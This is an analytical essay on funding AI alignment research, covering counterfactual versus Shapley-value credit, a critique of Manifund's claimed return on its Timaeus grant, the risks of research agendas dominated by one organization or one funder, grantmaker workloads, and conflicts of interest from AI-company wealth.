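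Another critic imagined a donor with $5,000 and two options. The first would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it anyway. The second would save one life and has no other donor. The donor's money would save an expected 0.003 lives through the first option, ignoring what the other donor would do with the money it didn't have to spend, and one life through the second. But if the two donors split the credit for the first option equally, each gets 1.5 lives, which makes it look better than the second.

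The case for Shapley values is stronger when funders can still influence each other. *Cooperative or competitive altruism* calls them the correct approach when parties cooperate, because they stop each party from claiming the whole result. Large funders also deal with each other repeatedly, so what one does this year changes what the others do next year. GiveWell worried about this in the Congo, where its grant covers about two-thirds of the cost of the campaigns and might lead other funders to commit less in future. But funders who coordinate can choose the best plan for their combined money without dividing the credit.

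A donor deciding whether to make a particular grant should estimate its counterfactual impact, including how other funders are likely to react. Shapley values are more useful afterward, for comparing the records of funders who supported the same success, because they divide the credit so that five funders can't each claim all of it. Neither method measures how valuable the success was, because both start from an estimate of its total value.

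### Did a grant to Timaeus grow 53-fold?

In August 2023 Timaeus received its first funding, $143,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors, who each get a budget from Manifund to distribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 that autumn, bringing the total for the year to $599,700. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, part of it conditional.

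Manifund values its $143,000 in funding for Timaeus as though it had invested in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. If Manifund's $143,000 had grown by the same multiple, it would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting up to then.

The 20% is a guess, which Manifund presents as conservative. Four of the seven people Resolution lists as its founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving described the grant as support for a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from UK AISI. Crediting Timaeus with 5% would give a 13-fold return, and 50% would give a 133-fold return.

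The calculation also leaves out dilution, which shrinks earlier investors' share of a startup when it sells new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same amount of equity each year. If it had sold 20% in each of four yearly rounds from 2023 to 2026, the three later rounds would have cut the first investors' stake to about half its original size (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Their return would be about 27-fold, and Manifund's grant would be worth $3.9 million, less than its whole regranting budget.

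An investor's return also differs from a donor's impact. A company's share price depends on the profit that buyers expect. Resolution's $160 million is a budget for research it mostly hasn't done yet, and if the research fails, the money will have been a cost. Timaeus's own results are better evidence of impact. Its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), written for donors on Manifund, reports that one line of work produced a position paper and a paper at a leading machine learning conference, and that Timaeus did not do another project it had planned.

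To estimate impact, a donor has to ask what would have happened without the $143,000. In its 2023 application on Manifund, Timaeus wrote that it had secured no other funding but had already applied to two other funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed. Within months, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it three times as much as Manifund had. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, later said that Manifund's money let the group start months earlier, which suggests it would probably have started anyway. Timaeus also wrote in the application that the agenda "would not exist without us". If true, that makes the team hard to replace, but not its first funder.

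Even if Timaeus would never have started, Coefficient would have spent the $32 million on something else. Using GiveWell's method, the return on Manifund's grant is:

$32 million × (1 − relative value of Coefficient's alternative) × chance that Timaeus would never have started ÷ $143,000

| Chance that Timaeus would never have started | Coefficient's alternative half as valuable | Coefficient's alternative 90% as valuable |
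|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2-fold | 0.4-fold |
| 20% | 22-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 50% | 56-fold | 11-fold |

These figures leave out Timaeus's research before the merger and the benefit of starting sooner, both of which count in Manifund's favor. They also leave out what Timaeus's other funders spent in the meantime. Still, reaching nearly 53-fold this way requires assuming about a 50% chance that Timaeus would never have started and an alternative only half as good. That probability looks too high for a group that raised $455,000 elsewhere within months.

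The evidence better supports a smaller claim that Manifund used to make. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) wrote that Manifund's regrantors were Timaeus's first funders, though not its biggest, and that speeding up the work by months matters when AI is advancing quickly. Manifund's 2026 post adds a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research, so a three-month head start for a safety project could be very valuable. But some of that head start may disappear if the project later has to wait for staff or computing power. The $143,000 grant could easily have been a good one without a 53-fold return.

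### What the next funder's check proves

Manifund's method treats each later grant as a sign that the earlier one has increased in value. That would be reasonable if the later funders had reached their own conclusions, but funders sometimes follow one another. Manifund says that public comments by two of its regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, likely helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* likewise describes the regrantors' written reasons as useful evidence for Timaeus's applications to larger funders.

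If so, Manifund's grant did more than its size suggests, because it attracted money as well as providing it. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant is weaker evidence that Manifund chose well. Suppose the fund had a 40% chance of supporting Timaeus without the regrantors' comments and an 80% chance with them. Manifund could claim to have attracted half of the $455,000, minus the value of whatever the fund would have supported instead. If the comments would have raised a mediocre group's chances just as much, the fund's decision is correspondingly weaker evidence about Timaeus.

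Coefficient's grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025 are better evidence, because by then Timaeus had two years of work to examine.

### Finding evidence

The most direct way to estimate replacement funding is to follow applicants who were turned down. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) did this for five net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered in 2012 and 2013 but not funded:

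| Country | Nets discussed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.5–1.8 million | Another funder paid within a couple of months |
| Senegal | about 600,000 | Delayed about six months |
| Sierra Leone | over 3 million | Delayed six to nine months, into an Ebola outbreak |
| Togo | 500,000 | Delayed at least 18 months |
| Cameroon | 2–12 million | Planned for mid-2016, about three years late |

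Other funders eventually committed money in all five cases, so counting only whether someone else paid would give a replacement rate of 100%. But malaria cases rose in Cameroon in 2015, and an expert GiveWell consulted thought the likely cause was old nets that nobody had replaced. GiveWell hadn't established that lack of money caused every delay, and five cases are too few for a reliable percentage.

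Nobody seems to have published a similar study of alignment research. UK AISI would be well placed to do one, since it could ask the 41 applicants it shortlisted but didn't fund in the first round of its Alignment Project whether they found money elsewhere, how long it took, and what they did if they didn't. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, but the details are fictionalized to protect applicants, so outsiders can't trace the real cases. Rejected applicants probably find replacement funding less often than the successful applicants would have, because those whom one funder rejects for poor quality are also less likely to impress the next. Any such study would need to allow for this bias.

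Delayed grants avoid some of this bias, because the funder wanted to support the applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund once recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. A private donor paid while the charity that administered the fund was still reviewing the recommendation. A funder can list its own slow grants and record what each applicant did while waiting.

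A sudden shortage of money affects many organizations at once. Bergal (2023) reported that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. A researcher could compare people who applied just before the change with similar people who applied just after. An organization that lost funding in the same period can show a donor what it cut, which is more reliable than a plan written to support a new application.

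Interviews can explain why other funders haven't paid for a group's work. According to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024), GiveWell spent $197,000 on research, mainly interviews, to learn why others weren't already funding programs that it considered cheap and highly effective. An alignment donor can do the same on a smaller scale by calling the two or three funders most likely to support a group. The donor should ask whether each funder has considered the group, how likely it is to fund the group if the donor doesn't, and by when. A funder who hopes the donor will pay has a reason to understate its interest, so the donor should also ask what it has done in similar cases. If a funder declined because it thought the research was poor, its answer is evidence about the quality of the research as well as about whether it would replace the donor's grant.

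## What happens to a research agenda with one main organization

An organization with no rivals tends to do well in estimates of counterfactual impact, because nobody else would do its work. But the lack of rivals also affects the research and makes slow progress harder to interpret.

### Poor work or a hard problem

When the only group on an agenda gets nowhere, either the group is weak or the problem is very hard. A second group working on the same problem would help a donor tell which. Bengt Holmström argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that judging people against each other is useful only because their rivals' results provide this kind of information, and competition itself has no value in his model.

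A simple model shows how much information they add. Treat a group's results as the sum of three independent things:

results = quality of the group + ease of the problem + luck

Every group on the agenda faces the same problem, so the middle term is the same for all of them. We assume that this term has twice the standard deviation of either quality or luck, and that all three are normally distributed.

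| Other groups on the same problem | Share of the variance in quality that a donor can infer from results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 41% |
| Very many | 50% |

The first rival adds 13 percentage points and the next three together add only 11, so a donor gains most from having a second group. But a rival has to face the same difficulty to be a useful comparison. A donor can learn very little about why a theory group is stuck from an interpretability group's results.

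Comparison can also keep costs down. A regulated monopoly has little incentive to cut its costs, so Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed paying each firm according to the costs of identical firms elsewhere. If other hospitals treat a certain illness for $10,000, a hospital receives $10,000 per patient and keeps the difference if it spends less. Medicare, the American health program for older people, pays hospitals in much this way. The method still works if firms differ, as long as the regulator can observe the differences.

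The funder of a sole organization can check salaries and office costs against those of other research groups, but it mostly has to rely on the organization's own estimate of how many people the research needs.

Yardsticks may also discourage investment that would make a firm efficient, according to *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999). Similarly, an alignment group might hesitate to build software that its rivals could use if their better results would make its own look worse.

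### Rescuing a failing grantee

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of state-owned firms in socialist economies. Their managers expected the state to cover any losses, so they had less reason to control costs or drop bad projects.

Even a careful funder can end up paying more for a research project that has lost money. Say a project has used up $3 million without producing anything, and another $1 million would bring results worth $1.5 million. The first $3 million is spent either way, so paying again makes sense unless the money would do more good elsewhere. If a second group could turn that $1 million into results worth $2 million, the funder would let the project end. With no second group, a funder who wants progress on this agenda pays, and gets $1.5 million of results for a total of $4 million. An organization that expects this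 has less reason to avoid such projects.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in alignment research. Redwood's leaders seriously considered closing in 2023, which suggests they didn't expect to carry on whatever happened. Funders seldom explain a renewal in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether it was a rescue or reasonable patience.

### Recruits, standards and reputation

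An early lead tends to grow. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a funding competition in which applicants just above the cutoff later accumulated more than twice as much money as those just below it. The winners had more resources for further applications, and some of the losers stopped applying. On a small research agenda, the first group to win a large grant can also hire most of the people who might have formed a second group.

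One critic wrote that MIRI had been the default place to donate or apply for a job for anyone who had just read that AI safety was important. It was also secretive, so outsiders couldn't learn in detail what it had tried or why it hadn't worked, and they risked repeating its mistakes.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI used to fund, credits MIRI with important progress but thinks it was something of an echo chamber. In Kosoy's view, it paid too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, partly out of hubris. Kosoy mostly didn't feel comfortable saying so while MIRI was funding the work, although MIRI never applied any pressure. If one organization pays most of the people who understand a subject, donors may not hear the best-informed criticism of that organization for years.

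A shared mistake is the larger danger. Peter (2015), in *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?*, compared MIRI with Xanadu, the leading developer of worldwide hypertext in the 1980s. Xanadu accomplished little, and the web later did much of what it had intended. Xanadu had assumed that its software had to make money, which seemed obvious at the time. Peter thought this assumption was probably not the main reason Xanadu failed, but worried that alignment researchers might share a mistaken assumption that no prominent person questioned. Having several organizations reduces this risk only if some of them start from different assumptions.

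When the only organization pursuing an approach gives up, people may conclude that the approach is hopeless. Kosoy believes this happened to agent foundations, when many people decided that anything similar was doomed after MIRI in effect declared defeat. MIRI's extreme pessimism also put people off, because anyone who took it seriously had little reason to try. Kosoy works on a related agenda and has an interest in its reputation, and the success of deep learning would have drawn researchers away in any case. Still, a rough calculation supports the complaint that people overreacted. If an approach has a 40% chance of being sound, and any one group would succeed with a sound approach 30% of the time, then one group's failure lowers the chance that the approach is sound only to about 32%.

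| Groups that have tried independently and failed | Chance that the approach is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 5 | 10% |

Several failed projects inside one organization are closer to one failure than to five if they all relied on the same leaders' assumptions.

### What one strong group does better

A few people who understand each other's work can often get further together than apart, especially if the subject takes a year to learn. They can share software and computing, and they need only one set of administrators. A larger organization can also offer more secure jobs. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reports similar arguments from the literature on science funding, along with the claim that large, stable grants let researchers take more risks.

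A single group also avoids accidental duplication, although some duplication is useful as a check on results.

Having one main organization makes dangerous findings easier to control, which is the benefit most specific to AI safety. If five groups make the same discovery, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 23%. This is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone. One proposal is to create new teams inside existing organizations, with limited access to the most sensitive work. That would limit leaks and let teams pursue different ideas, but they would all still depend on the same leaders for jobs and money.

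### When a leading scientist dies

The best evidence on how a dominant figure affects a field comes from biomedical research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. Each had led a laboratory's work on one or more narrow topics, and the paper examines what other people published on those topics afterward.

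To define subfields, they took each paper on which the scientist was the last-named author in the five years before death, and used an algorithm from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, to find others with similar content. The algorithm uses keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignores who wrote or cited a paper. This produced 3,076 subfields, with a median of 58 papers each by the year of the death.

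They then matched these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, using papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. The two sets followed similar paths before the deaths, so the economists attributed the later difference to the deaths. They left out the dead scientists' own papers.

| Papers in the affected subfields | Change relative to the comparison subfields |
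|---|---|
| By the scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| All papers | +5.2%, imprecisely estimated |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter | −3%, indistinguishable from zero |

Research grants changed in a similar way. The newcomers were mostly established scientists from other subfields, and few had been the dead scientist's direct competitors. They worked on the subfield's central topics but used newer ideas from elsewhere. Most of the growth came from papers that didn't cite the dead scientist.

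Deliberate obstruction can't explain much of this. Only three of the 452 scientists sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels in the five years before they died, and only three edited journals. More likely, outsiders didn't want to challenge a star. Outsiders' output rose by 13% after the death of a scientist with more citations than the median, but by only 4% after the death of one with fewer. Close colleagues may have kept some newcomers out. Outsiders' output rose less in tight-knit subfields, and not at all where more of the star's co-authors had served on grant review panels, but Azoulay and colleagues regard these comparisons as suggestive.

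The deaths of eminent scientists studied in "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" did not clearly make science more productive overall. The researchers who moved into the scientists' fields afterward published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that a gatekeeper may be useful when a field is new, because researchers can build on shared assumptions. This may apply to alignment, where most research agendas are new.

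### How much of this applies to alignment

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small research teams, such as pure mathematics. Such teams also do much of the work in alignment theory, so the difference in team size probably matters a great deal.

In the life sciences, the star's co-authors wrote only about 11% of the other papers in a subfield, so a modest increase among everyone else outweighed a large fall among the co-authors:

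0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5%

This is close to the measured change for all papers. If co-authors wrote 80% of the papers, as might happen on an agenda with one main organization, the same percentages would give a fall of about 15%:

0.80 × (−20.7%) + 0.20 × 8.6% ≈ −15%

Newcomers also need somewhere to work. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom could move to a neighboring topic without changing jobs. Few people outside alignment have jobs that would let them take up an abandoned theory agenda.

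Another difference is that an organization that gives up on its research signals to everyone that the research looks bad, while a scientist's death is no evidence about whether the scientist's ideas were right. This may be why outsiders moved into the dead scientists' subfields but mostly stayed away from agent foundations. The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that capable people avoid a subject because of who leads it. A donor could test this by asking researchers in nearby subjects why they have never worked on the agenda.

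### Concentrated and dispersed funding

Aagaard and colleagues reviewed 92 publications on whether funders should give large amounts to a few researchers or smaller amounts to many. Nineteen of the studies compared grant size with performance. In 17 of them, larger grants made no difference, were associated with worse performance, or brought stagnant or diminishing returns beyond some size. The other two found benefits from larger grants but didn't check whether those benefits diminished as grants grew.

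The funding level at which returns start to diminish varies widely. At one American institute for basic medical research, output rose only modestly once a laboratory had $250,000–300,000, and fell above about $750,000. At the American institute for mental health, returns started to diminish at around $4.5 million per grant. Mongeon and colleagues (2016), whose study is one of the 17, examined 12,720 researchers in Québec and found that the best funded did not stand out in output or scientific impact.

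Small grants may produce more new ideas for the money. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) analyzed 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine and counted how often grantees' papers dealt with topics that were just starting to spread. Researchers with larger grants produced more of these papers, but grants of under 5 million yen a year produced the most per yen.

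That result is weaker than it looks because it includes work that researchers would have done anyway. Ohniwa and colleagues took everything a researcher published on new topics in the six years after a grant began and divided it by the size of the grant. For example, a researcher might produce ten such papers without a grant, 11 with a grant of 1 million yen, and 30 with a grant of 10 million. By their measure, the small grant is far more productive, with 11 papers per million yen against three. But the small grant added only one paper per million yen, while the large grant added two.

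Most of this literature has similar limits. It relies heavily on counts of papers and citations, nearly half of the publications in the review cover medicine, and more than half are about the United States or Canada. It also mostly compares larger grants with smaller ones, rather than topics that have one research group with topics that have two. Several studies suggest that teams of about five to eight people are the most productive, and the average alignment organization has nine people. On this evidence, a donor has little reason to split up existing groups, and more reason to ask whether the next few million dollars would achieve more at a second group than at an already large organization.

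### The debate about starting more organizations

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, argued that AI safety needed many more organizations because existing ones were turning away people who could do useful work. He thought the applicants from a single Apollo hiring round could have staffed a handful of new groups. He guessed that there were two to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure covered those who could contribute within a month, and the high one those who would need up to six months and a good mentor. He admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate.

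Hobbhahn saw independent research as a poor substitute, because people with families or established careers rarely want to live from one short grant to the next. He also thought little would be lost if a group failed, since its staff would have learned something and could move on. He wanted funders to offer new groups of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person for about a year.

Critics had several replies, most of which he anticipated:

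| Objection | Hobbhahn's answer |
|---|---|
| Few people can lead an agenda, and large companies hire most of them | People learn to lead by trying, and a new group can begin by repeating or extending others' work |
| There are too few mentors | Many fairly junior people would make good mentors, and new groups would give them the chance |
| A few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, and they already have jobs | Nobody can reliably pick them in advance, and they achieve more with a team |
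| A new group might speed up dangerous AI development | Funders can choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and small groups can't afford to train frontier models |

The objection about leaders is most serious for a small theory agenda. A new interpretability group can learn from dozens of published projects, but a second group on an agenda with three researchers would probably need one of the three to lead it.

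Starting a new organization and expanding an existing one both add management work. A new organization needs its own managers and administrators, although Hobbhahn found good administrators easier to hire than he had expected. One commenter used to favor expanding existing organizations, but after talking to people who worked at some of them, concluded that growth was much harder than it looked and agreed with Hobbhahn.

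Ajeya Cotra, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more in the area and would be excited to fund some new organizations. But founders wouldn't necessarily find it easy to raise money there, and Cotra was very uncertain about how to think about starting new research groups. Cotra's team was also trying to hire. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had the impression that Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy making technical safety grants. If so, a lack of staff may have kept new groups from getting money as much as any judgment about their quality.

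One of Hobbhahn's two examples of people worth backing was Jesse Hoogland, whose work on singular learning theory he would have funded with at least $500,000 for a year. Hoogland's organization, Timaeus, soon found funding, and Apollo has also done well. But Hobbhahn had singled out Hoogland and ran Apollo himself, so neither organization's success is much evidence of how a typical new group would do.

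Since then the field has grown much larger, and Coefficient Giving has begun inviting people to found organizations. In 2023 Hobbhahn saw more capable people than positions for them, but Coefficient now reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Both may have been right, because many of the people Hobbhahn counted could have joined a team but not yet led one. An agenda can also lose its independent organization while funding for the field is growing, as happened when Timaeus merged into Resolution.

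### Signs to look for

A lack of outside replication is the easiest sign to check. A donor can search for papers that test or use the organization's results, leaving out any by its staff, former staff or grantees. If none remain, the field may just be too small for outside replication. The donor can then ask whether the organization has published its code and full proofs, so that a newcomer could at least try to replicate the results.

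It is also worrying if everyone who criticizes the work in detail is paid by the organization. Internal critics may be excellent but may not feel free to speak, as Kosoy found. Private conversations with people who left at least a year ago are likely to be more useful than another meeting with current staff.

The later careers of researchers who leave the organization are also evidence about its agenda. If ten have left and none has continued the agenda elsewhere, they may have lost faith in it, or they may have found nobody to pay for a second group. A donor should ask them which. MIRI does fairly well on this test, since Kosoy still works on a related agenda without MIRI's support.

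A donor can compare old plans and grant applications with later reports to see whether the organization changes its goals after each failure. Good researchers also change their goals when they learn something, and MIRI said openly in 2020 that its main research had largely failed. An organization deserves much less trust if it keeps missing its goals and says each time that the goal was never very important.

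## What happens to evaluation with one main funder

An organization with no rivals often has only one large funder. If that funder misjudges it, there may be nobody else with both the money and the knowledge to disagree.

A field with one main funder produces far fewer separate opinions of what something is worth than a market with many buyers does. Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony, and such a buyer can also push prices down. For example, a hospital that employs nearly all the nurses in a town can pay them less because they can't easily get a better offer elsewhere. In AI safety the effect on prices seems weak, since Coefficient Giving has been urging its strongest grantees to ask for more money.

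### Could another funder take over?

In 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, proposed measuring funder concentration by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if its main funder left. He considers this a better measure than the number of funders, and thinks many of Coefficient's grantees would fail the test. He also wrote that in AI safety Coefficient almost always gives at least ten times as much as any other funder. That overstates the gap between Coefficient and the largest other funders. By Manifund's November 2026 estimates, the OpenAI Foundation will give a quarter as much as Coefficient this year, and Longview Philanthropy a fifth.

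Whether other funders could replace Coefficient's support depends largely on how much the grantee spends. The table below shows how many of Manifund's twelve other funders could replace half of a grantee's budget with no more than a tenth of their expected giving in 2026, taking Coefficient's grants as the whole budget.

| Grantee | Coefficient's support per year | Half of that | Funders who could afford it |
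|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about $35M | $17.5M | 2 |
| Epoch AI | about $23M | $11.3M | 2 |
| Timaeus, in 2025 | $3.5M | $1.75M | 8 |
| A three-person theory group (illustrative) | $600,000 | $300,000 | 12 |

The OpenAI Foundation and Longview are the two funders that could afford Redwood. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and AI safety groups have no way to apply to it for funding. Redwood might also not want to depend on its money, because Redwood has investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Longview mostly recommends grants to its donors, so it would have to persuade them to fund Redwood.

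The theory group has the opposite problem. All twelve funders could afford to fund it, but few employ anyone who could tell whether its theorems matter. If Coefficient stopped funding the group, the others might assume that Coefficient had found something wrong.

### The case for several large funders

Lewars would rather see two Coefficients of the present size in 2027 than one twice as big. At present a single program officer can more or less decide whether a grantee survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He also argues that smart people catch each other's mistakes better when they work for different organizations than when they share an office. With two funders, the field would also be less exposed to the losses or scandals of one. The collapse of FTX in 2022 did great damage, although its funds supplied a fairly small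 part of the money.

One strong objection is that experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them away from Coefficient and would then make much the same decisions. Lewars answers that plenty of capable people work outside the usual circles, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. His answer is better for global health than for alignment theory, where a new recruit could need a year to follow the work. He concedes that inexperienced funders would probably make worse grants at first.

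Several funders would also duplicate work, and might fund the same gap twice. Lewars accepts these drawbacks. But a second investigation is useful to a donor who wants to know whether a group is any good, because it repeats the work of the first.

Lewars runs an advisory firm and a global health fund. The fund gives about $3 million a year, and he would like it to give $50–100 million. Both the firm and the fund could gain if new donors spread their money around, and he tells readers to discount his advice accordingly.

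### The most optimistic funder

Lewars takes the unilateralist's curse more seriously than any other objection. It applies to funders as well as to research groups deciding whether to publish, because a harmful project gets funded if even one funder misjudges it.

Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one and a 40% chance of rejecting a good project, and that their mistakes are independent.

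| Who decides | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 40% |
| Five funders, any of whom can pay | 41% | 1% |
| Fifteen funders, any of whom can pay | 79% | Almost never |
| Five funders, who pay only if most of them approve | 1% | 32% |

Lewars replies that the field would have fewer than fifteen large funders, not hundreds, but on these numbers that is not very reassuring. His better reply is that funders can share their assessments, while a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. The last row supports him, since five funders who defer to the majority do better than one on both counts. But a majority vote brings back much of the difficulty unusual projects have in getting funded. It makes sense to require wide agreement for work that could do serious damage, and to let one enthusiastic funder pay for work that would at worst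 waste money, which includes most alignment theory.

A dominant funder can itself make a harmful grant. A commenter on a post by Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 looks fairly terrible in hindsight.

### How much time each grant gets

In May 2026 Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there are only 30 to 60 such grantmakers in the world, though Hazell said he had low confidence in this number and spent 20 minutes on it. He had just left Coefficient, where he regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar get rejected or sit in a queue because nobody had time to evaluate them.

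Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators in November 2025 and evaluated over $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator. If those grants averaged about $1.8 million, as Coefficient's AI safety grants do overall, each investigator handled about 27. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other things, such as advising grantees. An investigator who did the same and worked 1,800 hours a year would have about 45 hours per grant, minus the time spent on rejected applicants. That is less than half the time Daniel Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda.

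Marcus Abramovitch doubted that grantmakers were so short of time. He divided his estimate of the field's size by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, or roughly three organizations, many of which would only need a renewal. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that starting new organizations takes much longer than answering applications, and that some renewals also deserve a lengthy review.

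Muehlhauser expected most of his team's new capacity to go into strategy and finding founders, so Coefficient could hire many more grantmakers without checking its existing grantees more closely. He wrote that Coefficient could not investigate every grantee's new funding needs every few months. Another commenter pointed out that the case for hiring depends on whether this way of creating organizations works, and had seen no evidence that settled the question. Hazell commented in June that, as far as he could tell, the field's grantmakers were investigating less rigorously than a year before.

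A typical grant at Coefficient still needs one colleague's approval, but that colleague may add little independent scrutiny. According to Hazell, the people who approve grants often lack the time or context to see why a grant is good, and part of a grantmaker's job is to explain and argue for it. Such an approver can spot a weak argument in the grantmaker's case but probably won't notice if the case leaves out a relevant fact.

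### Why a funder might be right to hurry

In an interview with Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, Cari Tuna said that uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction, and that she and her colleagues try to remind themselves to move faster. There is also little to investigate before making some good grants. Coefficient's chief executive gave one such grant as an example, chosen because it succeeded. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave $250,000 to a side project by some students, which became the research training program MATS. A longer investigation at the time would have found hardly anything more to read. The program's first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

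Quick reviews can be the right choice for a funder and still make its grants less useful as evidence of an organization's quality. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,000 hours, and 30% of applicants are strong. A quick review takes 20 hours and is right 70% of the time, while a careful one takes 100 hours and is right 85% of the time.

| Illustrative figures | Quick reviews | Careful reviews |
|---|---|---|
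| Applicants reviewed | 50 | 10 |
| Strong groups funded | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| Weak groups funded | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Chance that a funded group is strong | 50% | 71% |

A funder with plenty of money and little time should choose the quick reviews, because it will fund four times as many strong groups that way. But anyone who copies the funder's choices will back a weak group half the time. Donors who relied on Open Philanthropy's investigations have more reason to do their own now that Coefficient moves faster.

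### Personal ties

In 2023, Redwood's anonymous critics also described its ties to Open Philanthropy. Two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. A Redwood board member was married to a different grantmaker, and one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on the board. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked from Redwood's Constellation office, and Open Philanthropy paid for the space.

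The critics didn't show that any of this changed a decision. One reader asked whether the relationships overlapped with the grants, and whether the people involved could have influenced the grants. Another thought board seats were normal and responsible, and recalled that FTX's investors drew criticism for not having any.

A board seat helps a funder see problems early, but it also makes the funder partly responsible for how the organization is run. When the grant comes up for renewal, the funder is then judging some of its own work. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers instead.

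The critics' more important point for outside donors was that Redwood had little reason to write up its work for anyone else to evaluate, because Open Philanthropy already knew its plans and current thinking. A close relationship with a funder can therefore leave everyone else with less information.

Under Coefficient's policy, grant investigators list their relevant relationships and financial interests, and update the list at least yearly. The legal team can then tell the other approvers about a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant. Its choice depends partly on whether reasonable alternative reviewers are available, and there may be none for an agenda that only a handful of people understand. The policy therefore probably offers the least protection on grants that donors have the fewest other ways to check.

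### Money from AI companies

Financial conflicts of interest are about to become much larger. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that commitment at $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the size of Anthropic's giving will depend on its share price (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

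If a rule proposed by a safety group lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, the founders' pledge would shrink by $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. No single group would lose much, since each would have received only a small part of that money. But groups that hope for such money have a reason to be gentle with the company, and their donors have a reason to prefer groups that are. Some critics compare this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs. One Anthropic employee replied that owning shares didn't much affect the employee's own decisions, and that directing the money to good ends was worth the conflict of interest.

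Much of the new money could pass through the funder that already dominates. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new giving. A donor who wants a more independent opinion has at least one alternative, the Astralis Foundation, which according to Manifund takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

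Coefficient announced on October 22, 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures will donate all their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy separate from any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect.

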